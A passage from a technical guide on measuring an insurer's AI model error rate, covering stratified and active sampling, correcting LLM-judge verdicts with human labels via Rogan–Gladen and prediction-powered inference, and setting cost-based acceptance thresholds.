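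Such a gain may not justify the extra work for the insurer, because the method needs a verdict on each answer before it can choose the next query, and experts usually grade in batches. Shen and colleagues, who tested a version of TS-Neyman, point out that its final estimate may also be biased in a small sample, because earlier results affect how many labels each stratum gets. Morikawa and colleagues recommend setting a minimum number of labels per stratum, because a method that minimizes the overall error can neglect a small group that matters for safety or fairness.

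### Strata based on confidence or automatic scores

The insurer's strata are based on the subject of the query, but an evaluator can also base them on the model's stated confidence. Choi and colleagues asked models to answer multiple-choice questions and give the probability that each answer was correct. The models were often overconfident, but this did not bias the estimates because the researchers used confidence only to sort the answers into groups and measured each group's accuracy from labels. Sorting by confidence is useful as long as the groups have different error rates.

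GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly. In simulated audits of it with 200 labels, the typical error of the estimate was 4.56 percentage points with equal allocation, 2.46 with proportional allocation and 2.41 with the ideal Neyman allocation. A simple random sample, which ignores confidence, would have had an error of about 2.8 points. Equal allocation did much worse than that because most answers fell into a few confidence groups and it spent too many labels on the small ones. It works well for the insurer only because the insurer's strata are less uneven and the smallest has the highest error rate. An organization that knows little about its strata would be safer with proportional allocation plus a minimum number of labels for any small stratum it cares about.

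Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, reached a similar conclusion with scores from automatic graders. One of their tests used 19 question-answering systems whose answers people had already checked against the cited evidence. For each system, they sorted 1,000 answers into ten strata by automatic score and simulated labeling 250 of them. For at least ten of the 19 systems, proportional sampling from these strata had less than half the squared error of simple random sampling.

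They then used the scores to estimate each stratum's variance and divided the labels accordingly. Compared with proportional allocation, this lowered the squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, but the effect ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. The 71.7% increase came from a system whose highest-scoring answers had scores close to 1, which implied that evidence supported almost all of them. The estimated variance was therefore low, and the rule cut that stratum from 25 labels to 5, although people had found that only 77% of the answers were supported. The insurer could also label too few answers in a stratum if its judge model gave high scores to wrong answers about exclusions.

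Pilots gave mixed results in the same study. The researchers divided the second-stage labels halfway between the pilot-based and score-based allocations, then pooled all the labels. This gave a lower squared error than using the scores alone for 17 of the 19 systems, but the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. The same method helped in only one of eight comparisons based on human preferences. Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling within score strata.

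Their results also matter to an insurer choosing between assistants. Dividing labels by the scores made most individual estimates more accurate, but it identified the best of the 19 systems less often than proportional allocation did (97.2% of simulations, compared with 99.1%).

### Active testing and inverse-probability weights

Active testing gives each query its own chance of selection, rather than the same chance as every other query in its stratum. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method for machine learning models in general. A second model, called a surrogate, estimates how likely the tested model is to be wrong on each query, for example by predicting the right answer and comparing it with the tested model's answer. The evaluator then samples queries in proportion to that estimate.

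The resulting sample contains too many errors, so each case needs a weight that is inversely proportional to its chance of selection. If the evaluator draws n cases from a pool of N, and qᵢ is the probability of picking case i on each draw, then

estimated error rate = (1/n) × Σ yᵢ / (N qᵢ)

where yᵢ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Kossen and colleagues use a slightly more complicated weight that allows for drawing each case only once, but the difference is negligible when the pool is much larger than the sample.

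Suppose a cheap surrogate marks 200 of every 1,000 insurance queries as risky, and the insurer samples these four times as often as the others. In a test of 200 queries, about 100 will be risky ones:

| | Labeled | Wrong | Weight of each answer | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky queries | 100 | 28 | 0.4 | 11.2 |
| Other queries | 100 | 3 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Total | 200 | 31 | | 16.0 |

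With the weights, the estimated error rate is 16/200, or 8.0%, close to the true rate of 8.3%. Without them, the estimate would be 31/200, or 15.5%, nearly double the true rate. A team makes the same mistake when it reviews its assistant's lowest-confidence answers and reports the share that are wrong as its overall error rate.

Weights remove the bias, but they can make the estimate unstable if the surrogate is confidently wrong. If the surrogate gives a query one-twentieth of the average chance of selection, that query has a weight of 20. One wrong answer on that query would add 10 percentage points to an estimate based on 200 labels. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) limits such weights by mixing ordinary random draws with the targeted ones. If a fifth of all draws are ordinary, no weight can exceed 5.

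The original method retrained the surrogate repeatedly as labels came in, which takes a lot of compute for language models. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) instead used a small model as the surrogate, gave it a few labeled examples in its prompt, and didn't retrain it. On text classification tasks, this typically reduced the estimation error by 25% to 50% compared with random sampling, even when the surrogate had a tenth as many parameters as the tested model. They measured the average loss, which also depends on how much probability the model gave the right label, so the reduction could differ for a simple error rate.

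Active testing failed in one experiment because the dataset contained wrong labels. Of the 45 examples on which the tested model had the highest loss, 75% were mislabeled. A strong surrogate's predictions also tended to differ from these labels, so the mislabeled examples were unlikely to be sampled but had a large effect when they were. The method worked again after the researchers removed the suspicious examples. The insurer could have the same problem if its experts misgraded an easy query for which the surrogate predicted a low chance of error, because that mistake would get a large weight.

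Adapting the method to models that write out their answers has been harder. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that the version that weights each question individually did no better than random sampling. A surrogate often made wrong predictions about which questions would be difficult for the tested model, and the weights magnified those errors.

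They therefore used the surrogate only to form strata and divide the labels. It answers each question ten times, and the method measures how much the answers differ in meaning. Questions on which all ten agree form one stratum, and the rest go into four more according to the amount of disagreement. The number of labels for a stratum of size N is proportional to

N × (√(c(1 − c)) + 0.75)

where c is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one. The square root stands in for the unknown variation in the tested model's errors. Since it can't exceed 0.5, the constant 0.75 keeps the allocation fairly close to proportional. No question can have more than five-thirds the chance of selection of another, apart from rounding.

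Liu, Liu and colleagues tested this method on four benchmarks with known answers. With 70 labels, the method reduced squared error by up to 28% compared with random sampling. It also matched the precision of random sampling with 15% to 28% fewer labels. On graduate-level science questions, 22 labels gave as precise an estimate as 30 randomly chosen ones.

In their detailed comparison on one benchmark, the squared error, as a percentage of random sampling's, averaged 91.4% with proportional allocation, 90.9% with equal allocation, 83.7% with their method and 82.8% with the ideal Neyman allocation. These figures contain some simulation noise, since with 100 labels the method appeared to beat the ideal allocation by 5 percentage points, which is practically impossible. Its average advantage over proportional allocation is more convincing because it covers five labeling budgets. But all the questions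 had answers that a program could check, whereas an insurer would need a way to decide whether ten long replies about an exclusion mean the same thing.

A comparison with simple random sampling can also make active testing look more useful than it is. Liu, Zou and colleagues adapted a recent active method that picks individual answers and uses a pilot. For 18 of the 19 question-answering systems, the adapted method beat a version that picked answers uniformly, but it beat proportional sampling from score strata for only four.

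### Looking for rare, severe errors

Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a severe error that leads a customer to drop a valid claim. A simple random sample of 400 answers has a 67% chance of containing no such error. The insurer could instead label mostly answers that tell customers they are not covered. If these make up 5% of all answers but contain 80% of the severe errors, 1.6% of them are severely wrong. The insurer would expect to find about five severe errors by labeling 300 of them and 100 other answers, compared with 0.4 in the simple random sample.

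Five examples are useful for finding causes, but this division of labels is not the best for estimating how often severe errors occur. With this division, the standard error would be 0.14 percentage points, only slightly below the 0.16 points of simple random sampling. Neyman allocation would assign about 125 labels to the risky group and 275 to the rest, reducing the standard error to 0.10 points, which is still as large as the rate itself. The other answers need so many labels because each severe error found there represents a large part of the workload.

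Oversampling is even less suited to showing that severe errors are rare. If the 100 other answers contain no severe errors, the upper bound for the group they were drawn from is still 3% by the rule of three, so severe errors in that group could affect about 2.8% of the whole workload. A simple random sample of 400 with no severe errors would give an upper bound of 0.75%. The insurer may therefore want two samples, a random one to bound the overall rate of severe errors and a targeted one to find faults.

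Researchers have developed similar methods for failures that occur in only a tiny share of a model's outputs. The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) periodically shifts sampling towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses weighted sampling to estimate how often a model responds harmfully to a given request. For most requests, 1,000 weighted samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones.

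Both methods sample different answers to the same query. They could help the insurer learn how often its assistant gives a dangerous answer to a particular question, but not how many of its customers ask such questions.

A targeted search can miss the queries that cause errors without any sign that it has. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that one such method often finds no inputs that trigger the rarest failures, so it estimates their rate as zero. If the insurer's search finds no severe errors, the assistant may be safe, or the search may have missed the queries that cause them.

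## Correcting a judge model's count with human labels

A judge model can grade thousands of the assistant's answers cheaply, but the share it flags as wrong rarely equals the true error rate. If experts grade a random sample of the same answers, the insurer can use their labels to correct the judge's count. The choice of correction matters because, with 200 labels, one well-known formula gives a less precise estimate than the labels alone.

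### How the judge's mistakes add up

A judge passes most of the right answers and also some of the wrong ones it fails to catch:

pass rate = accuracy × sensitivity + error rate × (1 − specificity)

Suppose Judge A has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 60%. At the insurer's true error rate of 8.3%, it passes 0.917 × 0.98 + 0.083 × 0.40, or 93.2% of answers, which gives a measured error rate of 6.8%. Judge B, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, passes 85.0% of answers, which gives a measured error rate of 15.0%. Judge quality, J, is almost the same for both (0.58 and 0.60), but Judge A's count understates the error rate and Judge B's nearly doubles it.

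Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that a judge's wrong flags and missed errors, like a human reviewer's, cancel out at only one error rate. That rate is 4.8% for Judge A and 25% for Judge B. A judge overstates error rates below this point and understates those above it, which makes good and bad systems look more alike than they are. If the insurer cut its true error rate from 8.3% to 5.0%, the rate Judge A reports would fall only from 6.8% to 4.9%. Each percentage point of real improvement lowers the reported rate by J points, which is 0.58 for Judge A.

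### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the insurer knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, it can work backwards. Let e be the true error rate, f the share of answers the judge flags, s its sensitivity and c its specificity. Then f = e × c + (1 − e) × (1 − s), and solving for e gives

e = (f − (1 − s)) / J

The corrected error rate is (6.8% − 2%) / 0.58 for Judge A and (15.0% − 10%) / 0.60 for Judge B. Both come to 8.3%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and wrongly flag others.

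In practice the insurer has to estimate s and c from its calibration set, the answers that both the experts and the judge have graded. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate as

variance = [f(1 − f)/n + e² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + (1 − e)² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / J²

where n is the number of answers that only the judge has graded, and the calibration set contains m₀ wrong answers and m₁ right ones. Running the judge on more answers shrinks only the first term.

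A calibration set of 200 random answers contains about 17 wrong ones and 183 right ones. With 17 wrong answers, the standard error of Judge A's specificity is 12 percentage points. Specificity affects only the 8.3% of answers that are wrong, so this adds about 1.0 point of uncertainty. The standard error of the judge's sensitivity is 1 point, but sensitivity affects the other 91.7% of answers, so it adds nearly as much. Together they come to 1.4 points, and dividing by J raises that to 2.4 points. Estimating the error rate from the 200 labels alone gives a smaller standard error, 1.95 points.

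Lee and colleagues calculate when the Rogan–Gladen correction beats using human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 94% at the insurer's error rate. They must still be about 85% for a system that is wrong half the time, where the correction helps most. The researchers tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

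A different mix of labels would lower the standard error. Under their rule for dividing the calibration set, Judge A's set would have about 49 wrong answers and 151 right ones, and the standard error would fall to 2.1 points. A random sample would need about 590 labels to contain 49 wrong answers, so the insurer would have to add errors it found in earlier tests. It can't get them by labeling more of the answers the judge flagged, because the errors among those are ones the judge caught, which would make the judge's specificity look too high.

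*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. GPT-5.4 compared 65,704 pairs of comments. Among the pairs that people had also classified, it correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so J was 0.84. To get a confidence interval, the researchers repeatedly resampled the papers along with both of the judge's success rates. They acknowledge that they did not test whether these rates also hold for pairs of human reviewers, as the correction assumes, because the calibration set had no such pairs.

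### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them. A later version, PPI++, gives the adjustment a weight, λ:

estimate = error rate in labeled sample + λ × (share flagged in workload − share flagged in labeled sample)

If the judge flags a smaller share of answers in the labeled sample than in the rest of the workload, the sample was probably a little too easy, and the formula raises the estimate. A judge that flags too many answers does so in both groups, so its bias largely cancels out.

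The original PPI sets λ to 1, as if every additional flag meant one additional error. The best weight is usually smaller. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, when the judge grades far more answers than people do, the best weight is the share of flagged answers that are wrong minus the share of passed answers that are wrong. For Judge A, 73% of flagged answers are wrong and 3.6% of passed ones, so λ is about 0.70. With that weight,

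variance = (variance from labels alone) × (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the experts' verdicts and the judge's. A useless judge has a ρ of 0, and the method falls back on the labels. Here are the standard errors, in percentage points, for 200 random labels and unlimited judge verdicts:

| Method | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.4 | 3.7 |
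| PPI | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| PPI++ | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Rogan–Gladen does worse than labels alone because it uses the labels only to measure the judge's mistakes. PPI++ also uses them to measure how many answers in a random sample are wrong.

The two methods are more closely related than they look. Fiedler shows that PPI++ turns into Rogan–Gladen if λ is set to 1/J. Suppose the experts find 12 wrong answers among 200, Judge A flags 7 of those 12 and 3 of the 188 right ones, and it flags 6.8% of the whole workload. It has flagged only 5.0% of the sample, so every method that uses the judge raises the estimate, by 1.8 points times its weight:

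| Method | Weight | Estimated error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0 | 6.0% | 3.5% to 10.2% |
| PPI++ | 0.67 | 7.2% | 4.6% to 9.8% |
| PPI | 1 | 7.8% | 5.0% to 10.6% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.76 | 9.2% | 4.3% to 14.9% |

The first interval is the Wilson interval. The last uses Lee and colleagues' method, which adds one correct and one incorrect verdict to the counts for sensitivity and the counts for specificity. The PPI intervals use the normal approximation.

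All these methods adjust the judge's count towards the experts' verdicts, including the mistaken ones. If the labels come from the single reviewer described in the section on grading, the estimate will approach 9.3% instead of 8.3%.

### When each correction is right

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, even the original PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also prove that PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any standard method can be. They then tested the methods on votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using people's verdicts on a random 10% of the comparisons. The 90% intervals for the win rate were on average 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen.

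However, that test was unfavorable to judges. Each calibration set had only 41 to 49 labels, and by the textbook formula those labels alone would give an interval about 25 points wide. J was between 0.14 and 0.46, so the judge provided little information for any correction to use. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports a more typical benefit. On the R-Judge benchmark, the judge's raw count was off by about 13 points, and corrected 90% intervals were 16% to 20% narrower than intervals from labels alone. Narrowing the intervals that much without the judge would take roughly 40% to 55% more human labels.

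Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for a different reason. They are concerned that the calibration set may come from somewhere else, such as last year's test, and have a different error rate. In a simulation, they held the tested system's accuracy at 50% and varied the accuracy in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. PPI was biased whenever the two accuracies differed, but Rogan–Gladen was not.

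The insurer would face this problem if ten points of its traffic moved from routine questions to disputed exclusions, which would raise its true error rate to 11.1%. Judge A would then flag 8.4% of answers. With last year's labels, Rogan–Gladen would correctly give 11.1%, while PPI++ would give only 9.4% because its weight discounts the difference in flag rates between the labeled and judged answers. That discount is appropriate when both sets come from the same workload, since the difference is then mostly chance. When they come from different workloads, the difference may reflect a real change in the error rate, and dividing by J, as Rogan–Gladen does, is right.

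But Rogan–Gladen works here only if the judge grades the new mix as accurately as the old one. Suppose Judge A catches 45% of errors about disputed exclusions and 78% of the others, which still averages 60% on last year's mix. After the shift, it would flag 8.0% of answers, and Rogan–Gladen would give 10.3% instead of 11.1%. Chen and colleagues leave such shifts to future work. I don't think the two papers contradict each other, because they assume different things about where the labels come from. An insurer that can label a new random sample should do that and use PPI++, and fall back on Rogan–Gladen when only old labels are available.

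### Reusing labels to compare two systems

Reusing old labels can reverse the ranking of two assistants. It is especially tempting in such a comparison, because the organization could measure the judge's mistakes on one assistant and apply the same correction to both. Suppose the insurer's current assistant has an error rate of 8.3%, and a rival has 9.0% but sounds more confident, so Judge A catches only 50% of its errors. The judge flags 6.3% of the rival's answers. Correcting that count with the 60% sensitivity measured on the current assistant gives the rival an error rate of 7.4%, below the current assistant's 8.3%.

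Fiedler found a severe case of this on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in academic subjects. The test compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B, using two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B. The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals, as estimated with Mistral Large:

| Method | Math (true difference +0.3) | Biology (true difference +4.8) |
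|---|---|---|
| Raw judge verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma 3 was better than Qwen 2.5, but with Mistral Large as the judge, Rogan–Gladen with shared labels put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. The correction made the raw verdicts' error much worse. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma 3's, so its verdicts barely separated Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. The other judge's J was also lower for Gemma 3 (0.18, against 0.53 for Qwen 2.5), and its shared-label estimate was −21.8 points.

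PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overstated its lead. Doubling the number of labels narrowed the interval to 9.0–19.5 points, which still excluded the true difference. When J is low, PPI++ relies mainly on the labeled questions, so it may have overstated the lead because those questions happened to suit Gemma 3.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system and checking whether the two values differ. In biology, this check would have clearly warned against sharing labels, because the 95% intervals for the difference excluded zero with both judges. In math, both intervals included zero, yet Rogan–Gladen with shared labels still indicated a difference between two nearly equal models. Failing to detect a difference in J therefore doesn't show that sharing labels is safe. The check also requires labels for both systems, so much of the labeling that sharing would save has to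 be done anyway.

If each version has its own human labels, a correction can remove a bias that affects one version more than the other, even if nobody has noticed it. Arawjo constructed an example in which an assistant gives feedback on practice job interviews. New style rules improved the feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also made it shorter, and the judge was biased toward long answers. On 60 interviews, the judge scored the new version 0.08 points lower than the old one. After correction with 15 human labels per version, the new version was 1.43 points ahead, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

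The usual measures of agreement did not reveal the problem in that example, since the judge and the human labels agreed very well (0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Arawjo also simulated right-or-wrong verdicts from biased judges and found that, even with an agreement score (kappa) of 0.81, a standard test on the raw verdicts could show a difference between equally good systems about 37% of the time. Arawjo therefore recommends correcting the verdicts no matter how high the agreement is.

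### How many labels a judge can replace

The correlation ρ also determines how much expert time a judge saves. With m human labels out of N judged answers, PPI++ is about as precise as

m / (1 − ρ² × (1 − m/N))

labels without a judge. For a right-or-wrong verdict, ρ² = J² × e(1 − e) / (f(1 − f)). The table applies both formulas to Judges A and B, and to the strict and lenient judges from the section on grading, for 200 labels and a very large N:

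| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | ρ² | Equivalent labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 98% | 60% | 0.58 | 0.40 | 335 |
| Judge B | 90% | 70% | 0.60 | 0.22 | 255 |
| Strict judge | 92% | 90% | 0.82 | 0.41 | 337 |
| Lenient judge | 98% | 25% | 0.23 | 0.11 | 224 |

J does not reliably predict how many labels a judge saves. The strict judge is much better than Judge A at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it saves no more labels because there are so many right answers and it wrongly flags 8% of them. Reducing false flags is also the best way to improve Judge B. Raising its sensitivity from 90% to 98% would increase ρ² from 0.22 to 0.50, whereas raising its specificity from 70% to 90% would increase ρ² only to 0.35.

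Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and dropping the judge if ρ² is below 0.2. In simulations with 1,000 judged items, a judge with a ρ² of 0.4 made the human labels as informative as about 1.5 times as many labels used alone, and a judge at 0.6 made them as informative as about 2.3 times as many. At 0.2, the gain could be as small as 6%.

Kim turns the same relationship into a planning formula. If a study would need n* human reviews without a judge, then with N judged answers it needs

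n = N(1 − ρ²) / (N/n* − ρ²)

With a ρ² of 0.70, 65 human reviews and 2,000 judge ratings can replace 200 human reviews. Adding more judge ratings can't reduce the human reviews needed below n(1 − ρ²), where n is the number needed without the judge. Here that minimum is 60. For the insurer and Judge A, about 120 human reviews could replace 200. Kim also considers assigning more human reviews to groups of answers that the judge grades less accurately, but this saved at most 12.9% of the reviews in the examples tested, and barely 2% when the judge's accuracy varied less between groups.

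The insurer can get most of the benefit without judging all 120,000 queries. If the judge model grades 2,000 answers, the insurer's 200 human labels are as informative as 314 would be without the judge. At the prices in Soumik's tests, the 2,000 verdicts would cost between $2 and $30, while an expert would need nine and a half hours to grade 114 more answers at five minutes each. The insurer also has to pay to run the assistant on the additional queries and to develop the judge.

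The insurer needs an estimate of ρ² before the test to decide how many labels to collect. This estimate usually comes from a small pilot, and a pilot with only a few wrong answers can easily overestimate ρ². The insurer would then collect too few labels. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per system and treats 15 as the absolute minimum. Those figures are too low for the insurer, because 30 random answers would contain only two or three errors on average, and no errors 7% of the time.

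### Bounded judges and small groups

With few human labels, estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity can be far from the true values. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) constrains these estimates. Its method uses the labeled answers to calculate a plausible range for each, then finds the combination of the AI system's error rate and the judge's sensitivity and specificity that best explains all the human and judge verdicts while staying within those ranges.

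The method accepts a small bias in return for less random error. On real data, its mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with PPI++ and similar methods. Dividing the answers into groups by the judge's confidence and applying the method to each group gave reductions of up to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few labels. The method uses the same labels to set the ranges and to estimate the error rate, and the researchers' theory doesn't cover this reuse. An insurer that needs a defensible confidence interval would be safer with PPI++.

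In their theory, a mistake in the judge's false-flag rate biases the estimate (1 − e)/e times as much as an equal mistake in the share of errors it catches, where e is the AI system's error rate. At the insurer's error rate, that ratio is 11. If the insurer assumes that Judge A wrongly flags 3% of right answers when it really flags 2%, the estimate is biased as much as it would be by an 11-point mistake in the share of errors caught.

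A judge can also improve estimates for a small part of the workload. Thirty human labels on disputed exclusions give a standard error of 8.4 points for that group's error rate. If Judge A makes mistakes there at its usual rates, using PPI++ within the group would reduce the standard error to about 6.2 points. The real gain could be smaller because the insurer would have to estimate the PPI++ weight from about nine errors.

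Several automatic signals may help more than one. In *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, Zhang and colleagues estimated how accuracy varied with features such as a question's difficulty or length. They had 50 to 200 correct labels for each set of 500 questions, plus six signals for every question:

- a judge's average score over three prompts
- how much those scores differed
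- comparisons with the answers of three other models
- the tested model's own confidence

The method subtracts each signal's local average, so a signal that is consistently too high or too low doesn't bias the result. It then learns how much weight to give each signal. Across eight benchmarks, its squared error was 5.5 times smaller than with labels alone. When the method used only the judge's score, it improved on labels alone by only 5%, and with 50 labels it did worse than labels alone.

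The insurer shouldn't expect a fivefold gain. The judge in this study, Claude Opus 4.6, was far stronger than the three models it graded, and the benchmark questions had definite answers that the judge could often work out itself. Disputed exclusions are harder to check that way.

### A procedure for the insurer

1. Finish the judge first. The insurer should write and adjust its instructions on the development set, then leave them alone. Arawjo warns that even reading a few disagreements and changing the prompt makes the judge fit those answers too well, and the correction then underestimates its mistakes elsewhere.
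2. Draw about 2,000 queries at random from the full list, run them through the assistant, and have the judge grade every answer.
3. Choose 200 of those answers at random for the experts, who grade them without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the insurer labels more disputed exclusions than their share of the traffic, it has to apply the correction within each stratum and combine the results by traffic share.
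4. Calculate ρ² from the 200 pairs of verdicts. If it is at least 0.2, use PPI++. If the judge and the experts agree on all 200 answers, the formula will treat the judge as perfect. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary answers to the labeled set, one that the judge wrongly flags and one that it wrongly passes.
5. When comparing two assistants, label answers from both, preferably to the same queries.

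The report should give the corrected error rate with its interval, the judge's raw count and the error rate estimated from the labels alone. It should also state the judge's exact version and instructions, how the insurer chose the labeled answers, and which correction it used. Fiedler recommends adding sensitivity, specificity and J, each with its own interval. Readers should be able to see the interval for specificity because it will be wide with only about 17 wrong answers.

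If ρ² is below 0.2, the insurer should drop the judge and report the estimate from labels alone. It should set this rule before seeing the results, or it may be tempted to keep whichever estimate looks better. It can try to improve the judge, but then it needs new labels to test the improved version. Dropping the judge also makes sense when labeling is quick, for example when an expert can check a claim calculation in a few seconds.

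A judge that flags nothing is useless for either correction. In Zhang and colleagues' study of a food-ordering assistant, the automatic check passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, while people confirmed 23 separate defects. Such a check has a J of 0, so Rogan–Gladen would divide by zero, and the check would add nothing to the human labels in PPI++.

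## Deciding whether the measured error rate is low enough

Whether an error rate of 8% is low enough depends on the task. Before testing, the insurer therefore needs to set the highest error rate it will accept and a rule for comparing the test result with that limit.

### Calculating a tolerance from costs

The tolerance depends on what errors cost, how often staff catch them in time, and how many errors the present process makes. Suppose the assistant saves the insurer $2 per query, mostly in staff time, and the insurer estimates the following:

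| | Routine coverage questions | Claim calculations | Disputed exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error that reaches the customer | $12 | $76 | $80 |
| Cost of an error that staff catch first | $2 | $4 | $5 |
| Share of errors that staff catch | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Average cost of an error | $10 | $40 | $65 |
| Staff's own error rate | 4% | 6% | 20% |
| Break-even error rate for the assistant | 24% | 11% | 23% |

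The last row is the error rate at which using the assistant costs as much as leaving the work to staff:

break-even error rate = staff error rate + saving per query / average cost of an error

For claim calculations, this is 6% + $2/$40, or 11%. The formula assumes that an error costs the same whether the assistant or a person makes it.

For the whole workload, the insurer needs the average cost of the assistant's errors, which depends on where they occur and can be estimated from the development set. If more than half of the errors there are in disputed exclusions, as in the true workload, the average is about $50. Staff errors currently cost about $3 per query, so the assistant breaks even at an error rate of ($2 + $3)/$50, or 10%, which the insurer adopts as its tolerance.

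That figure is sensitive to the guesses behind it. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reviewed 17 studies of generative AI in hospital documentation and administration, and found that output of good average quality could still contain serious errors and need a lot of checking. If checking cost the insurer 75 cents per answer, the saving would fall to $1.25 and the break-even rate to 8.5%.

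Staff may also catch fewer errors as they come to trust the assistant, a tendency called automation bias. *Guidance on selecting and evaluating AI auto-segmentation systems in clinical radiotherapy* (Rusanov, Ebert and colleagues, 2025) lists it as one of five main sources of bias. If staff caught a quarter of the assistant's wrong claim calculations instead of half, the break-even rate would be 8.9%. The insurer can measure the catch rate by adding known errors to the answers that staff check.

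A tolerance is also useful only if the measured errors are the ones that cost money. Rusanov and colleagues tested six commercial systems that outline organs on medical scans. They note that the most widely reported score, the overlap between two outlines, is a poor guide to how long staff need to correct an outline.

The insurer may want a lower limit on the error rate than costs alone would set. It is unlikely to accept a 24% error rate on routine questions, because customers who get wrong answers to simple questions will stop trusting the assistant. Singapore AISI also recommends naming failures that are unacceptable at any overall error rate, then fixing and retesting the system until they no longer appear. For the insurer, one such failure might be telling customers that they have no right to appeal.

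### Comparing the assistant with staff

Where costs are mostly guesswork, comparing the system with the current process may be easier to defend. Singapore AISI suggests human performance, an earlier version or a similar system as the reference point. An insurer that tests the system on past queries already has its staff's answers to them. Experts can grade the staff's and the system's answers by the same rule, without knowing which of the two wrote each answer.

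Suppose they do this for 400 queries. The assistant and staff are both wrong on 10, only the assistant is wrong on 23, and only staff are wrong on 18. That makes 33 errors for the assistant and 28 for staff. If b and c are the numbers of queries that only the assistant and only staff got wrong, and n is the total,

difference in error rates = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

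The assistant's error rate is 1.25 points higher, with a standard error of 1.6 points. Two separate samples of 400 queries would give a standard error of 1.9 points, because one might happen to contain harder queries than the other.

The insurer could decide in advance to accept an assistant that is at most 3 points worse than staff. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the difference is 1.25 + 1.645 × 1.6, or about 3.9 points, so this assistant would fail.

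Comparing the system with staff can be unfair if staff learned something by phone that the log doesn't contain. Matching staff may also be too low a standard. If staff have a 20% error rate on disputed exclusions, that might be a reason to train them as well.

### The acceptance rule

The insurer should accept the assistant only if the upper confidence bound on its error rate is below the tolerance. A one-sided 95% bound suits this decision because the insurer only needs protection against an error rate that is too high. It can calculate the bound with the Wilson formula from the section on small samples, using 1.645 in place of 1.96.

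With 16 errors in 200 answers, the upper bound is 11.7%, so the assistant fails at a tolerance of 10%. With 64 errors in 800, the observed rate is still 8%, but the upper bound is 9.7% and the assistant passes. The smaller test had too few answers to show that the assistant's error rate is below 10%, but failing it doesn't show that the rate is above 10%.

The insurer can extend a failed test only if it planned a second stage in advance, such as grading 200 answers first and another 600 if the assistant fails. It would then allow a 2.5% risk of wrongly passing the assistant at each stage, instead of 5% in a single test. Under this stricter limit, 64 errors in 800 answers would give an upper bound of 10.1% on the error rate, and the assistant would narrowly fail.

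The same rule works for an estimate corrected with a judge model, where the upper bound is the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors. In the earlier example with Judge A, PPI++ gave an estimate of 7.2%, with an upper bound of about 9.4%, so that assistant would pass.

### Accepting a bad system or rejecting a good one

The test can go wrong in two ways. The insurer might accept an assistant whose true error rate is above 10%, or reject one whose rate is below it. The acceptance rule limits the first risk to about 5%, whatever the sample size, but the second depends heavily on the number of labels:

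| Answers labeled | Most errors allowed | Chance of passing if true rate is 5% | If true rate is 8.3% | If true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 13 | 87% | 22% | 6% |
| 400 | 30 | 99% | 32% | 5% |
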